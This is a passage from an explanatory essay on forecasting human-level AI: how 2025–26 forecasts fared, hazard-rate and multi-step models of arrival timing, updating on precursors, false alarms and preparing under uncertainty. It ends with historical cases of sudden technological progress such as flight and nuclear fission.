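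Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to its older rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Second, he misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every half-year gives a forecast of 10% after another 18 months, but the score will reach 32% if it keeps doubling. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he thinks his forecasts have been more accurate since.

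He did better on the time horizon, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026. But he thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by then may turn out too high.

### A proof expected in 2054

The largest recorded miss was about when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize). In December 2024, the AI researchers' median forecast was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

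Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The researchers had expected to wait about thirty years but waited less than two.

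In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight. People can predict grind fairly well because they have seen how long similar work takes. They have nothing to measure when an insight is missing, and Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could date. Forecasts that depend on a missing insight should therefore come with a much wider range of dates.

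Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many researchers may have agreed. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in maths. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

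### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

Much of the scenario *AI 2027*, which looked extreme when it came out in April 2025, has held up well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of events with the pace in the scenario, where 50% means events take twice as long as the scenario described. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February and, with more data, at about 75% in July. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% from the group's later work.

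The overall figure combines predictions that differed widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June, as in the scenario. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. AI was speeding up research less than the scenario described, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

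Their grades also depend on their own choices. For example, the time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace they meant to predict but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure to 75%.

The scenario had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If the pace implied by the grades held from April 2025 onward, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, or between about August 2027 and December 2028 at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought in February that it would take somewhat longer, because they expected slower growth in computing power and research staff.

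Company leaders' forecasts have usually been too early. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that the prediction hadn't come true even at Anthropic. In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* said it might well be true of new code in general. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, 18 months after the prediction.

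Whether Amodei's prediction was nearly right depends on what he meant by "90% of code". The online assessment *Dario Amodei* marks it as false "in the relevant sense", because AI can produce many lines of code without doing most of a programmer's work. A reader replied that Amodei had probably meant lines of code. By that measure, the prediction came true about a year late, but it was further off as a forecast about programmers' jobs.

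Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18. The prediction about code fits this rule, but others fit less well. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists as missed Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Musk's prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading. Whether Altman's was wrong depends partly on what counts as joining the workforce, since agents were doing useful work by then.

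### Who chooses the forecasts

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. He ranks superforecasters and the public as furthest off, followed by AI experts, who did somewhat better but still expected progress to be too slow. He finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

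But Todd chose which forecasts to include, and many of them concerned benchmarks and revenue, where growth had been unusually fast. The AI Forecast Ledger, which collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", gives the opposite impression. By September 2026 it listed five settled forecasts, only one of them a success. Such predictions are often bold promises with short deadlines, so most of the failures on such a list will be overestimates.

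One way to avoid this problem is to choose the predictions before anyone knows the results and then grade all of them, as the investor Nathan Benaich does in the annual *State of AI Report*. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the report graded its ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong. A prediction with several conditions counted as right only if it met all of them. This record is more mixed than Todd's, though the totals don't show whether the misses were too early or too late.

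Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress. Both had set their questions in advance, and they studied different forecasters in different years, so the finding doesn't depend on Todd's choices. There is less evidence on AI's wider effects, and it is mixed.

### What carries over to human-level AI

These errors might lead someone who expects AGI in 2050 to move the date earlier, but how much earlier depends on what caused them. A forecaster whose starting figures are four months old will be about four months behind however distant the target is, which matters a great deal for a one-year forecast and hardly at all for a 24-year one. Underestimating the speed of progress is more serious because the error grows with the length of the forecast. If everything took two-thirds of the expected time, a 24-year wait would become 16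 years. But that assumes the fast trend will last and that continuing it would lead to AGI.

The error about the Millennium problems is harder to convert into years. Researchers were wrong about which tasks would be hard for AI, which was solving famous problems in mathematics while it still couldn't do many ordinary jobs. HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on whichever task AI masters last, and we can't infer that date from very early success at mathematics. That success does weaken the argument that human-level AI must be far away because it needs new insights, so forecasters who relied on that argument should be less sure of their late dates.

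Good benchmark scores also don't always mean that AI can do the corresponding job. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human experts' score on RE-Bench, a benchmark METR designed to track the automation of AI research, yet companies still needed their researchers. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but its usefulness grows at the slower pace expected by people with long timelines.

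Revenue doesn't fit Patel's pattern. Customers paid for AI far sooner than even the AI Digest's optimistic respondents had forecast, and Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most of the panel had expected 4%. But most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd says they were right. AI can bring in a lot of revenue by helping with many tasks before it can do a whole job. Revenue is therefore better evidence of usefulness than test scores are, but still weak evidence about full automation.

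The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture and cheap green hydrogen, which depend on building and operating expensive equipment. HLMI and full automation of labour both require robots that can do every kind of manual work. If robots develop more like carbon capture than like language models, forecasts of those two events could be too early, even though forecasts of test scores were too late. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher avoid this problem because that AI can work on computers.

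So far, there is little sign that the people who best predict AI's near future also have the best view of its distant future. In the AI Digest survey, respondents with short timelines predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those with long ones. People can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what they mean, which is a large part of the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, near-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk.

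Some of the tournament's remaining questions, due in 2030, are more relevant to forecasts of human-level AI. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, though the answer will depend on what Bostrom counts as AGI.

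## How a wide spread of dates affects the chance of surprise

Forecasters who cannot narrow down the date of human-level AI can still work out how likely it is to surprise them. The chance depends on how wide their range of dates is and whether they could see signs beforehand that would narrow it. Simple calculations illustrate this, though they are not forecasts.

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If they are right, anyone planning to be ready by 2047 faces a 10% chance that HLMI will arrive at least 20 years before that deadline.

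### A median that never gets closer

Those two points are almost what a constant hazard rate would produce. The hazard rate is the chance that HLMI arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If the rate is always *λ*, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

At a constant rate of 2.9% a year (*λ* = 0.029), the cumulative probability reaches 10% after about 3.6 years and 50% after about 24 years (ln 2 / 0.029). The survey's figures were 4 and 24 years.

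With a constant hazard rate, the chance that HLMI arrives in the next year doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. Suppose a researcher held this belief in 2023 and learned nothing afterwards except that HLMI had not arrived. Their median date would be 2057 in 2033 and 2067 in 2043, always 24 years away. They would never give more than a 13.5% chance of arrival within five years, so a government that waited for that estimate to reach 20% would never start preparing.

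If the rate were 4.5% a year, the chance of arrival within five years would always be 20%. The same government would start preparing at once, but it would never learn whether HLMI was getting closer.

A forecast date that keeps receding doesn't prove that the forecaster is guessing out of habit, though people often mock such forecasts. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, judged from a chart of past forecasts that the median had moved later by about one year per calendar year. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable and anything later seems overconfident. That may explain the shift, but the median would also move one year later each year for someone who consistently believed in a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of arrival in any year if the technology hasn't arrived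 already.

More recent surveys don't fit the pattern. The median forecast was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the implied annual hazard rate rose from 1.5% to 1.8% and then 2.9%. Grace and colleagues also found that the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 10% chance moved from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. Researchers as a group were evidently changing their forecasts in response to what they saw.

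In practice nobody knows the hazard rate, and a long wait is itself evidence that it is low. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, treated each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the version he used most, the estimated chance for the next year, after *n* years of failure, is

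p = 1 / (X + n),

where 1/*X* is the chance he would have given the first year. Someone who starts with *X* = 25 has a median 24 years away. After ten years without AGI, their median is 34 years away. They therefore become less and less worried until AGI arrives.

Davidson's central estimate, which also allowed for growth in computation and the number of researchers, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He deliberately ignored evidence of how close AI had come to AGI. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), he counted this among the main weaknesses of the approach. It also means that someone who relied on the model alone could get no warning from precursors.

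### Averages that hardly anyone believes

A constant hazard rate fits the survey's combined forecast, but it may not describe what any individual researcher thinks. For example, 1,000 researchers could each be certain of the year human-level AI will arrive but disagree about which year. If 100 of them name dates within 3.6 years, 500 name dates within 24 years, and the rest follow the same curve, their average is the constant-hazard forecast.

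After ten years without HLMI, about 250 of these researchers have been wrong. If they drop out, the median date among the rest is again 24 years away. The share of the remaining researchers who expect HLMI within five years also stays at about 13.5%, so counting them would give no more warning than the average does.

Real researchers are less certain than this, but their disagreement still widens the average of their forecasts. The variance of that average is the mean of the individual variances plus the variance of the central dates. If two forecasters each have a standard deviation of five years, and their central dates are 10 and 40 years away, their average forecast has a standard deviation of almost 16 years.

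*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that if individual forecasts have the right amount of spread, their average has too much. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this result to forecasts of when something will happen. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, points out that people are often overconfident, in which case averaging their forecasts can bring the spread closer to what it should be.

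The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could be too high if most researchers judged their own uncertainty well, or about right if they were overconfident. Overconfidence seems more likely, given how far apart their answers were. Either way, the average shows how much a reader who trusts all the researchers equally should worry, but not whether any of them expects warning before HLMI arrives.

### Steps that people can see

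Suppose instead that HLMI requires five steps, one after another, each with its own constant hazard rate and an average duration of five years. The median wait is 23.4 years, almost the same as before. But the chance of arrival within four years is only about one in 700, compared with one in nine under a single constant hazard rate, because all five steps would have to go unusually fast.

The forecast then changes as people see steps completed:

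| Steps completed | Median wait | Chance of arrival within five years | Chance of arrival within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 years | 0.4% | Almost none |
| One | 18.4 years | 2% | Almost none |
| Two | 13.4 years | 8% | 0.1% |
| Three | 8.4 years | 26% | 2% |
| Four | 3.5 years | 63% | 18% |

A government that waits to prepare until HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years would start after the third step, probably several years before HLMI arrives. Because HLMI can't arrive without the third step, the government would always have that warning. If the hazard rate were constant and the median nearly the same, the five-year chance would never reach 20%, so the government would never start preparing.

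This only works if people can tell when a step is complete. Someone who believes in the five steps but can't see them can only go by how much time has passed. After ten years they would give a 14% chance of arrival within the next five, and after 20 years, 30%. Davidson also tried a model with several steps in sequence, and set it to have the same chance of success in the first 100 years as his simpler one. After 50 years of failure, the two models gave annual chances of success within about a factor of two of each other. He had assumed nothing about how many steps were already complete, so there might have been only one left.

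The AI Futures Project's milestones are one attempt to name real steps: first an automated coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, then top-expert-dominating AI. The list could be wrong or incomplete, and some steps might not come in order. Davidson considered a version in which AI has to master separate abilities, such as driving, teaching and consulting, in any order. People would still need to know how many of those abilities were left.

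The length of the last step matters as much as recognising the earlier ones. If the last step averages one year instead of five, the median wait after the fourth step falls from three and a half years to about eight months. Forecasters disagree about whether the last step would be that short. If it might be, acting on the third step is safer, because the median wait after that step would still be about four and a half years.

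### Revising a forecast after a precursor

Real precursors are rarely as clear as a numbered step. Bayes' rule shows how far one should move a forecast. If *A* is arrival within five years and *E* is the appearance of the precursor this year,

P(A | E) = P(E | A) · P(A) / [P(E | A) · P(A) + P(E | not A) · P(not A)].

Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years. The forecaster also thinks a precursor, an AI that can run a research project without help, has a 60% chance of appearing this year if human-level AI is that close, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the precursor appears, the chance of human-level AI within five years rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), which is 60%. If it doesn't appear, the chance falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72), which is 10%.

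The size of the change depends on the ratio between the 60% and the 10%, not on how impressive the precursor is. If those figures had been 90% and 60%, seeing the precursor would have raised the forecast only from 20% to 27%. Two sensible people can therefore respond very differently to the same news. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, someone who thought a proof would take most of the abilities that make up human-level AI should have moved their date a great deal, while someone who had always expected AI to master mathematics long before office work should hardly have moved theirs.

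The forecaster in the example knows beforehand that there is a 20% chance their forecast will end the year at 60% and an 80% chance it will end at 10%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 20%. This equals the current forecast, as it must for anyone with consistent beliefs.

Such a forecaster expects revisions to average zero, but may know which direction is more likely. In this example, there is an 80% chance of a small fall and a 20% chance of a large rise. A forecaster may keep lowering the probability just because something they are watching for hasn't happened yet.

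Pruss (2023) gives an everyday example, which he credits to the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable engineer will come at some time between 8 am and 4 pm, and the customer thinks morning and afternoon equally likely. The engineer won't come at exactly eight, so the customer is bound to wait at least briefly and become slightly more confident of an afternoon visit. If every minute is equally likely and nobody has come by ten, the chance of an afternoon visit is 67%. The customer could foresee this increase, but starting at 67% would have been a mistake because the engineer might have come at nine.

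Forecast dates drift in the same way. Someone who believes in a constant hazard rate of 2.9% can be about 97% sure that in a year their median date will have moved a year later. A long run of revisions to *earlier* dates is harder to explain, because the passage of time alone pushes dates later. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that many people became much more worried about AI after each new model came out. He thought this could make sense if the improvement had surprised them, but that they should have been worried already if they had expected it.

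Forecasters can also revise their probabilities too much, both up and down. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test for this without knowing the right forecast. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). For someone with consistent beliefs, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the precursor example, both are 0.04.

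Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. If people who forecast AI are similar, part of the 2025 shift to later dates, and of the 2026 shift to earlier ones, was probably an overreaction to news.

The published dates can't show whether forecasters are consistent. Augenblick and Rabin also proved that any series of revised averages could come from a consistent forecaster if the possible values are spread widely enough. To test AGI forecasters, someone would have to regularly collect their probabilities for one fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2035.

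### False alarms and late ones

Suppose experts sound an alarm whenever they see a 20% chance of HLMI within five years. If their forecasts are well calibrated, events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. Four in five of these alarms will be followed by five years without HLMI, even though the experts judged the probability correctly. If they sound three alarms, each covering a separate five-year period, there is a 51% chance that all three will be false.

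A stricter rule would mean fewer false alarms but less time to act. In the five-step illustration, an alarm after the third step has a 74% chance of being false and a 2% chance of leaving less than a year before arrival. If people wait for the fourth step, the chance of a false alarm falls to 37%, but the chance of having less than a year rises to 18%. If the last step averages one year, an alarm after the fourth step will almost never be false, but 63% of the time it will leave less than a year.

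The best threshold depends on what the preparations cost and how much they would help. If they cost *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* when HLMI arrives, they are worthwhile on average when

p > C / L,

where *p* is the chance that HLMI arrives in the period they cover. If the preventable loss is ten times the cost, it makes sense to prepare at any chance above 10%. Responding to five alarms at 20% would cost five units and save ten on average, even though four of the five preparations would go unused. If each response cost three units, the five would cost 15 and save only ten.

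A government could therefore set different thresholds for different measures. It could write an emergency plan at a 5% chance and save very expensive measures, such as halting a whole industry, for when the chance is much higher. Some preparations also last, so a government that trains officials to understand AI after the first alarm won't have to pay the full cost again at the next one.

This arithmetic leaves out how false alarms damage the credibility of the people who raise them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient is trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Every warning was reasonable, because nobody knew which dose would be toxic and the risk rose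 with each increase.

A false alarm should reduce trust more when the warning was more confident. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the experts are right about the 20% chance and that the true chance is only 2%. After one five-year period without HLMI, the probability that the experts are right falls from 50% to 45%, and after three such periods to 35%. If the experts had said 90% instead, a single false alarm would have cut it to 9%. Astral Codex Ten makes the same distinction, and limits the defence of repeated warnings to dangers that grow over time. The defence doesn't apply to someone who predicts at every election that the winner will abolish democracy, because the chance doesn't automatically rise from one election to the next.

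The philosopher Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Ord expects people to treat *AI 2027* this way, because many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction. A forecaster who says "a 20% chance within five years" but is quoted as saying "within five years" can lose as much trust, if the five years pass without it, as one who was nearly certain.

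### Preparing without knowing the date

The main argument for preparing early is that an early date isn't safe to ignore just because a late one is more likely. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the plausible range to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander similarly criticises moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If people have no idea when something will happen, it may happen soon.

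Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to 100, and he gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. A government using the 20% rule would already be preparing if it followed Ord's full forecast, but might think it had a decade to spare if it had heard only the median.

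Waiting for a clearer answer is useful only if one is likely to come. Under the constant hazard rate, a government that waits five years takes a 13.5% chance that HLMI will arrive in that time. If it doesn't arrive, the government knows no more than before about how long remains. In the five-step illustration, the government could wait through the first two steps at little risk, as long as it could see them happen. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until AI is already transforming the world, when only hasty responses will be possible.

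Forethought's essay recommends that governments, universities and civil society put more effort into preparing for early arrival than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives early. Relatively few people are working on AI safety now, so each of them can also make more difference. But Ord worries that specialists in AI safety have already gone beyond guarding against early arrival and now make plans that depend on it.

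That bet has a drawback, because some of the most useful work is slow. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to having much influence. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A ten-year project would have a 75% chance of finishing before HLMI under the constant hazard rate, and a 95% chance in the five-step illustration. Ord guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for early AI.

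Work that takes years to produce results also has to suit a world that has changed. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may have built a strong chip industry of its own. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies will lose much of their value if human-level AI comes late. Campaigners who promised it would come early may also have lost their influence by then.

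Early dates still deserve attention, but these drawbacks are a reason to prefer preparations that would be useful whenever human-level AI arrives, such as better measurement of AI's abilities. Measurement could give years of extra warning if progress comes in recognisable steps. It will give less warning otherwise, but will still help a government understand the systems it has to deal with.

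## Historical cases and the question of sudden progress

People who argue for preparing early often tell stories about experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. Three popular examples are about Wilbur Wright and the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi. The stories are mostly true, but retellings leave out some details that affect what we can learn from them about human-level AI.

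### Powered flight

Wilbur Wright and his brother Orville first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Five years later, accepting a medal in Paris, Wilbur admitted he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". *Not within a Thousand Years* includes another account by Wilbur, in which he had predicted that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years", and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives both this version and the one about their lifetime. All three are later recollections, so nobody knows exactly what Wilbur said.

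Wilbur made the prediction after a disappointing season of gliding. The brothers' new glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal's published tables of air pressure on wings. That autumn they tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel. On 24 October, about two months after leaving camp, Wilbur wrote to his father that they would prepare a table "much more accurate than that of Lilienthal" (letter reproduced by Smithsonian Education). Flight had seemed so distant partly because the brothers were using bad data, which they began replacing within weeks.

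The engineer Octave Chanute, who had watched the Wright brothers glide, was more hopeful than Wilbur. He told them that nobody had ever achieved better results. Chanute was comparing their glider with earlier ones, while Wilbur was thinking about how far they still had to go.

Most people learned of the Wright brothers' 1903 flight long after it happened. According to The Henry Ford's *The Wrights*, the brothers spent the next five years in relative seclusion, and their secrecy led people to doubt that they had flown. They silenced the sceptics with public flights in France in 1908. Orville later recalled in Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* that flight was "generally looked upon as an impossibility" until then. The public's warning time was therefore negative, since many people didn't accept that flight was possible until about five years after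 the first one.

### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". *The Times* and *Nature* both reported the remark, as *Advent calendar #23* (2011) recounts. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, quotes a fuller version in which Rutherford limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge".

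He was right within that limit. Two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released a lot of energy. But so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the splits released. Neutrons were more promising because they have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. James Chadwick had identified the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before.

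Rutherford may also have been more worried than he sounded. The historian John Jenkin argues that he deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. In 1916, Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he once wrote privately to a friend that he slept soundly, because if atoms could set off a general explosion, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". That letter predates the discovery of the neutron, so it can't settle what he believed in 1933. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* lists Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr among the physicists who shared his doubts about atomic energy, and they had no obvious reason to pretend.

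Other scientists had taken the idea seriously for decades. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. Badash and colleagues found that the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, still came as a shock when it was announced in early 1939. Physicists had thought atomic energy might be useful one day, but they did not know which discovery would make it so.

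The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard came closest. In the same month as Rutherford's speech, he realised that if a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, each of those could split another nucleus, and so on. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he was considering, because he had not yet turned to uranium.

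When Szilard urged Fermi to keep fission research secret in early 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. Some people now tell this story as one in which Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction was impossible, less than four years before he ran the first one.

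Fermi's 10% forecast looks less foolish because events with a 10% chance do happen, and he was checking for this one within weeks. His colleague Herbert Anderson recalled, in an account from the American Institute of Physics, that Fermi thought fission would quite likely release some extra neutrons and immediately designed an experiment to find out. He doubted whether there would be enough for a chain reaction. By mid-March he, Szilard and their colleagues had estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction seem just possible.

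He and Bohr also thought in 1939 that nobody would build an atomic bomb for many years, if ever. They were picturing a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. Nuclear physicists that year generally assumed, as Badash and colleagues put it, that "the next generation" would make any such weapon. By spring 1940, physicists in Britain had worked out that a bomb could use a rare form of uranium, and one in the United States had realised that reactors could make plutonium. Uranium and plutonium bombs both existed by August 1945.

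The public knew more about the prospect of an atomic bomb in 1939 than it did just before the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Newspapers discussed the possibility openly in 1939, but then physicists stopped publishing their results, so most people heard little more until the bomb was used.

### Why people remember the failures

Rutherford had made much the same forecast in 1914, when he told American scientists that the atomic bombs in a recent H. G. Wells novel did not then seem at all promising. Hardly anyone quotes that forecast, which held up for a quarter of a century.

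Many technologies have also arrived roughly when people planned. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing people on the Moon before the end of the decade, and astronauts landed in July 1969. Biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished it in 13. Both projects relied on principles that specialists already understood, so they mostly required hard work and money. The atomic bomb became such a project between 1938, when nobody could have drawn up a sensible schedule for it, and 1942, when an insider could have.

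A list of famous failed forecasts can't show how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts said "not within five years" about 1,000 technologies and were right about 950 of them. A book about only the other 50 would make the experts look much less reliable than they were.

To judge how much an expert's doubt is worth, someone would have to know how often experts express such doubts when a technology is close and how often they do so when it is far away. Suppose they doubt that a technology will arrive within five years in half the cases where it does, and in 95% of the cases where it doesn't. If the chance of arrival was 10% before anyone asked them, their doubt lowers it to

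0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 5.5%.

Experts who failed to foresee half of all imminent technologies would still give useful opinions if they doubted distant technologies more often. If they doubted both equally, their opinions would be worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks experts' doubts are close to worthless. He argues that not seeing how to build something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Rutherford's two forecasts fit this claim, but two forecasts are too few to establish it.

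### A search for sudden jumps

A better method is to collect data on many technologies and count the surprises. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, researchers examined 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the energy of particle accelerators. They measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a trend had been rising by *r* units a year, and it went from *x₀* to *x₁* in *t* years, the size of the jump was

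(x₁ − x₀) / r − t.

For example, if a trend had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year jump. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

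| Event | Trend | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
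| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

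Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32% as an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. Its guess is that a closer investigation would confirm about a third of these by AI Impacts' standard, or 8% of the 50 technologies.

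Trends in the AI Impacts study averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in any 20-year period is about 2%. This may be too low for modern technology, since most of the jumps came after 1800. Much smaller jumps could also surprise people. If they expect human-level AI in 24 years, a jump of 20 years' progress would bring it almost immediately.

Jumps are also not always surprising. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that early aeroplanes were already about as fast as ocean liners but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Over the next 16 years they gained speed and range, and once they could fly across the ocean, the speed record for crossing it jumped. Anyone tracking the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this.

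People could have foreseen the missile jump in the same way. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so the first rocket with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

Progress in superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, surprised physicists. They had understood their best theory to rule out superconduction at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Then, within two years, they found materials that superconducted at 30 degrees and at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

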